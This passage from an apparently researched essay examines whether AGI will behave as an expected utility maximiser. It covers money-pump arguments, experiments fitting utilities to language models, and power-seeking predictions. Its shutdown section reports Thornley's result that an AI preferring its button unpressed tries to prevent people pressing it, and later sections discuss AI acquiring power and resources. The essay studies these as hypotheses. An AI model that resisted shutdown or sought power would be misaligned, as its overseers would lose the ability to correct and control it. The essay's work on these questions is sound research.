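Bales doesn't think that intractability settles the matter, because an AGI might approximate an expected utility maximiser with reasonable resources. But van Rooij and colleagues point out that for many of these problems, finding an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the best one is just as hard as finding the best one. They regard tractable approximations as the exception, and think anyone who relies on one should show that it exists.

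Bales's other suggestion, that an AGI might act as a maximiser only in some situations, holds up better. A choice problem that is intractable in general can be tractable in the situations an agent usually meets. Bales adds that an AI trained with current methods might come closest to maximising expected utility in situations that resemble its training.

An agent can also satisfy the axioms with little computation if its preferences are simple. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that agents can maximise certain simple classes of utility function in a reasonable time, but not many others. An agent with one of the harder functions can approximate it and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and no longer come close to maximising its original function. Developers who care about the AGI's performance could reasonably prefer the first option.

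The last cost Bales describes arises when one AGI builds another. Suppose the builder has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and wants a successor that satisfies Transitivity. The successor can't share all of the builder's preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C. Someone then offers to replace the successor's C with A for £1, and the successor pays. The builder prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor has paid £1 to make things worse. Reversing a different preference would cause the same problem with a different pair.

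This drawback is real if the builder cares about outcomes and not about which system produces them. But it is limited, because a successor that ranks A first won't pay to leave A. A successor that inherited the whole cycle could go round it like the dean's candidate, paying £1 for each swap. After one lap it would be back at C with £3 less, which is worse by the builder's preferences too.

Grace has asked more generally whether incoherent agents have any reason to become coherent. The victim of a money pump loses money, but it wanted every trade along the way, so it is unclear why it should count the loss and ignore the improvements. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth one apple and also two apples. They can chain swaps like these to get from almost anything to almost anything else without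 making a trade they mind, and they could use this to justify becoming either more or less coherent.

Grace observed that people seem to become more coherent over time, and asked why. Her question raises a difficulty for Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving AI would repair its own preferences. It matters less for the argument from how people build AI, because developers don't share the AI's cyclic preferences and can see that it is wasting their money.

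### Coherence as people see it

Yudkowsky's own claim doesn't require complete immunity, because it covers only incoherence that humans could predict in advance. His Arbital page gives an example of incoherence that might remain. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps prove it. An AI asked about A alone might give it a low probability. Asked about A and B together, it thinks of the lemma and gives the pair a higher probability, even though two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone. He also allows for incoherence that does the agent no harm, and so isn't worth even a little computing power to remove.

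A LessWrong commenter responded to Bales by defending a similar idea with a comparison to chess. An above-average player makes mistakes, but a poor player can't tell which moves are mistakes, so the poor player's best prediction may be that the other will play good moves. Likewise, someone who can't exploit an AI might do best to model it as maximising utility. The commenter admitted that this is a little circular, because whether a move is a mistake depends on how outcomes are scored. People may not know what an AI wants in the way they know what counts as winning at chess.

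*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes the idea of a limited observer precise for probabilities. If traders can consider only small groups of statements at a time, the most they can be sure of winning from a model, for a given total stake, equals the largest inconsistency within any one group. Checking every group of a fixed size takes a manageable amount of computation, but checking all the statements together is notoriously hard. So protection against limited exploiters can be computationally feasible when protection against unlimited ones isn't, much as Yudkowsky supposed.

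Bales reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts a weaker form of Avoidance, which says that AGI will be pushed towards being unexploitable, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. He suggests that this pressure might apply to most of its dealings with humans.

Bales says only that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh its benefits, without putting numbers on either. This is convincing for full immunity, since the most obscure inconsistencies take a lot of work to find and are unlikely to matter, but much less convincing for a money pump as simple as the dean's, which a developer could easily spot and fix.

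### Violating the axioms on purpose

Some researchers want to build AI systems that violate the axioms, because they think this would be safer. One reason is that it is hard to make an AI that people can switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises Thornley's results on this problem. He proved that an AI that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an AI with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also proved that an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

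Thornley has proposed giving an AI a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that it would have no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown. Such an AI needn't be exploitable, since agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by following the right policy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the proposal to assistants that do many different tasks. An assistant that adds up its rewards across all of them has an incentive to steer its users towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give it complete preferences between histories with the same schedule of tasks, but leave gaps between histories with different schedules. The assistant would still try to do each task well, but would have no consistent reason to influence which tasks it was given. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

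Benavoli and colleagues would give up two of the axioms. They drop Completeness because people can't always compare their options. Someone who has to pick between two incomparable answers may pick differently on different days, and an AI that learns from these choices will treat the person as irrational, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

They also drop the Archimedean property, which plays the role of Continuity, so that an instruction to shut down can take absolute priority over the AI's other tasks. No amount of success at a task would then make up for evading shutdown. Such a preference makes an agent quasi-exploitable in Bales's sense. If every useful action carried a tiny risk of interfering with shutdown, an AI that took the priority literally would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that risk. Its designers would need a way to make it ignore negligible risks.

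Keeping an AI incoherent could also be difficult. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible, but only if the design could withstand both training pressures and the AI's attempts to improve itself. Eric Drexler has suggested optimising AI systems to use little computing power, so that they would keep some incoherence because removing it would take more computing power than tolerating it. But as computing gets cheaper, any developer who ignored this advice would gain a growing advantage over those who followed it. Peter Eckersley proposed handling moral uncertainty by having the AI follow a randomly chosen moral theory for each decision, but while following one theory, the AI could rewrite the whole system to favour it.

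## What utility functions predict, in theory and in experiments

Bales thinks that even if the EU argument showed that an AGI would act as if maximising expected utility, people could not use this to predict anything about what it will do. He rejects Informativeness, the claim that they could, because any behaviour maximises expected utility, given the right utilities and probabilities.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

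Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades could reflect cyclic preferences, but the agent may instead care about which fruit it has at which time. It might assign a utility of 10 each to having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, 0 to any other fruit at those times, and −1 to each penny spent. Refusing every trade is then worth 10, because the agent still has an apple at time 3. Stopping after one trade is worth 9, stopping after two is worth 18, and making all three is worth 30 − 3 = 27, so an expected utility maximiser with these preferences would make all three.

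The same method works for anything an agent does. The agent maximises expected utility under a function that assigns positive utility to performing exactly those actions and 0 to everything else.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised this objection to Yudkowsky's argument in 2018. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah and asked what would have to count as an "outcome" for the objection to fail. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, no observed choices can be incoherent. The passenger in Yudkowsky's taxi example, for instance, may prefer histories that include a round trip.

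If an outcome is the state of the world at a single moment, the passenger seems to have paid to end up where they started, although they never return to exactly the same state, since they are older and have new memories. This definition also rules out some sensible goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment wouldn't show whether they had succeeded. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

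The objection also applies to money pumps, because calling an agent exploitable assumes something about what it cares about. The candidate in the dean's office has lost $60 for nothing only if they don't enjoy swapping contracts.

Bales proposes limiting the utility functions that people may attribute to an AGI, and adds in a note that they must also limit the probabilities they attribute to it. Otherwise, an AI that wants only money could give all of its money to a stranger and still be maximising expected utility, if it were certain that the stranger would pay back double. Assuming that an AGI's probabilities roughly follow the evidence would rule out such certainty. With both limits, some behaviour no longer fits the model, so the model can turn out to be wrong.

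However, the limits have to be true of AGI, and showing this requires knowledge of future systems. The EU argument was attractive because it seemed to need very little such knowledge. Bales suggests two ways to get it. One is to argue abstractly, for instance that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. The other is to study current AI, assuming that AGI will be a recognisable descendant of it.

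### Fitting utilities to language models

Several groups have fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. They fix a list of outcomes in advance and assume that a model values each outcome the same in every comparison. Under that assumption, the fruit trader's choices can't be explained by saying that the trader values a banana differently at different times, unless the list includes outcomes such as "a banana at time 1".

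Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to answer "A" or "B". To allow for noise in the answers, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is then

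P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the model should pick x half the time. If the gap between them equals the square root, it should pick x about 84% of the time.

These utilities fitted larger models better. The probability of finding a cycle among three outcomes also fell as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A model that answered by flipping coins would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

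If the pressure to be competent pushes AI towards being unexploitable, as Bales's weaker form of Avoidance holds, we would expect more capable models to have fewer cycles. But the result doesn't show that avoiding exploitation played any part in reducing them.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, looked for preference cycles using gambles from experiments on people. A typical choice was between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a total of 60,000 choices, varying the order of the gambles and how they wrote the odds and prizes.

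Because the models' answers varied, Song and colleagues tested two statistical versions of Transitivity. One requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The other supposes that the model draws a transitive ranking at random for each choice. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence against Transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and 7 of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although this formatting shouldn't matter to a consistent chooser.

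In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a wider set of tests on twelve models. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always answering with one of the listed options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
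| Reflexivity | Treating two copies of the same portfolio alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Becoming indifferent somewhere on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

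Only the transitivity test comes close to one of Bales's axioms. A model with no ranking of two portfolios could still get full marks for completeness by naming either one. The continuity test involves ordinary investment risks, so it can't detect an agent that refuses even a tiny risk of disaster. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition from Bales's Independence, which concerns mixing two options with the same chance of a third. The lotteries in *Utility Engineering* are more relevant to Bales's Independence.

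Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity. When both options were the same portfolio, these models put more than 95% of their probability on one of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. But they also found the bias when the portfolios were only nearly identical. In those cases, a trader who controlled the order of the options could presumably get a model to accept a slightly worse portfolio, and then do it again. The transitivity scores wouldn't reveal this weakness, because Buchanan and Foster average each comparison over both orders before looking for cycles. Mazeika and colleagues and Song and colleagues also combine the two orders.

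### Whether the utilities predict anything else

A utility function is more useful if it also predicts behaviour unlike the choices used to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to choices between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a particular country. The utilities predicted the models' answers on held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 across the 28 fits.

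They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which.

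The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Adding an instruction to try hard reliably improved the results in 25 of the 28, and the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the main result.

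A maximiser that could make its preferred outcome more likely by writing a better essay would normally do so. The result therefore counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals that these models pursue in general. But Bales's point about probabilities also applies here, since a model that didn't believe in the sponsor could have strong preferences but no reason to try harder.

Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence that the models didn't ignore the promise. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse than when there was no prize, winning 40.5% of comparisons. However, training to avoid harmful requests might produce this effect whatever a model believes about sponsors.

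They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This finding and the museum fire question suggest that fitted utilities may predict what a model picks or recommends much better than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, which could differ.

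### Incoherence as inconsistency

The fall in cycles seems to conflict with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis, which Bales cites, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested this hypothesis using a different measure. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

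error = bias² + variance

The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer every time and above 0 when its wrong answers vary between attempts.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent by this measure on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

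None of this requires violating the axioms. An agent that is indifferent between two answers and picks at random satisfies them but can have a lot of variance. The dean's candidate has cyclic preferences, which violate the axioms, but makes the same three swaps every time and so has no variance. The measure also compares a model's answers with the right answer, not with the model's own preferences. Because it is a share, it can rise while the model makes fewer errors overall.

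So as models get larger, their average preferences could contain fewer cycles while their remaining errors on hard problems become less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* is better evidence about how AI systems fail at long tasks than about whether anyone could money-pump them.

### What isolated choices leave out

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are possible, and roughly measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses. But a model that splits its answers evenly might be indifferent or might have a gap. Thornley's test for gaps could help tell the two apart, but none of these experiments used it.

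Offering "can't decide" as an answer may not work either. In one experiment in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models read a description of someone's preferences and had to compare bundles of goods. They almost never answered "can't decide" when the description left the comparison open, although they got every matched comparison right when the description settled it. The researchers supplied these preferences, so the experiment didn't test the models' own, but a model that can't recognise a gap in the preferences it reads about may not report a gap in its own.

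Isolated choices also leave out the history that a money pump depends on. Song and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, asked each question separately, so a model couldn't take its earlier choices into account. Such a test couldn't detect Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. A model could also give consistent answers to separate questions and then change its preferences halfway through a series of trades.

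The experiment that comes closest to testing exploitation concerns probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models how likely a share's return was to fall within various ranges. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Anyone who could bet at those odds could buy a third of a unit on each separate range, sell a third of a unit on the combination, and make (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the share did.

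Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit of this kind for each set of answers. This profit averaged about 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse, so a bettor who wrote the questions would have an advantage.

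*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports that deployed models were open to Dutch books across separately asked questions. It also reports that training against a limited adversary removed the problem on material the model hadn't trained on, although one run with a larger model still failed.

Andrews and Sarkar didn't place any bets, and their results concern credences, which Bales takes for granted in his argument. None of these studies put a model through a money pump by making it a series of offers and counting what it lost.

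### Predicting power-seeking

Omohundro wanted to predict that AI systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. Expected utility theory doesn't predict this on its own. If an agent's utility function rewards only the exact actions it goes on to perform, it has no use for extra resources unless acquiring them is one of those actions.

Bales suggests in a note that a "broadly-scoped" utility function could fill the gap. Such a function covers long periods and large areas, and is hard to satisfy. One example gives 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An AGI with this function could win more games by surviving and acquiring resources. The prediction depends mainly on how broad the goal is, so evidence about what goals AGIs will have matters more here than evidence about whether they will avoid money pumps.

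Two later papers on power-seeking cite Bales's doubts without relying on them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". In a note he says he is sceptical of the argument from exploitation, citing Thornley and Bales. He asks what an agent would do if its utility function were drawn at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also that options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. An agent choosing between a laboratory and a newspaper, for example, might get more power from either, depending on what it wants. Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will pursue power is more useful for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

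In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He notes that arguments from the first claim to the second often assume that AI agents optimise goals in roughly the expected utility sense. He cites Bales for doubt about this assumption, but sets the doubt aside because he has another objection. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This objection applies to expected utility maximisers too, since a utility function can include those concerns.

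Bales wonders whether the expected utility model adds much once people know what an AGI's goals are. He recommends keeping it but using it alongside other models, including looser ideas of goal-directedness, predictive processing (a theory from cognitive science that the mind works by predicting its inputs), and game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions. He calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

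The experiments give some support to this advice. For the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, a fitted utility function predicted very well which of two outcomes a model would choose, but whether the prompt told the model to try hard was a better predictor of how well it would write.
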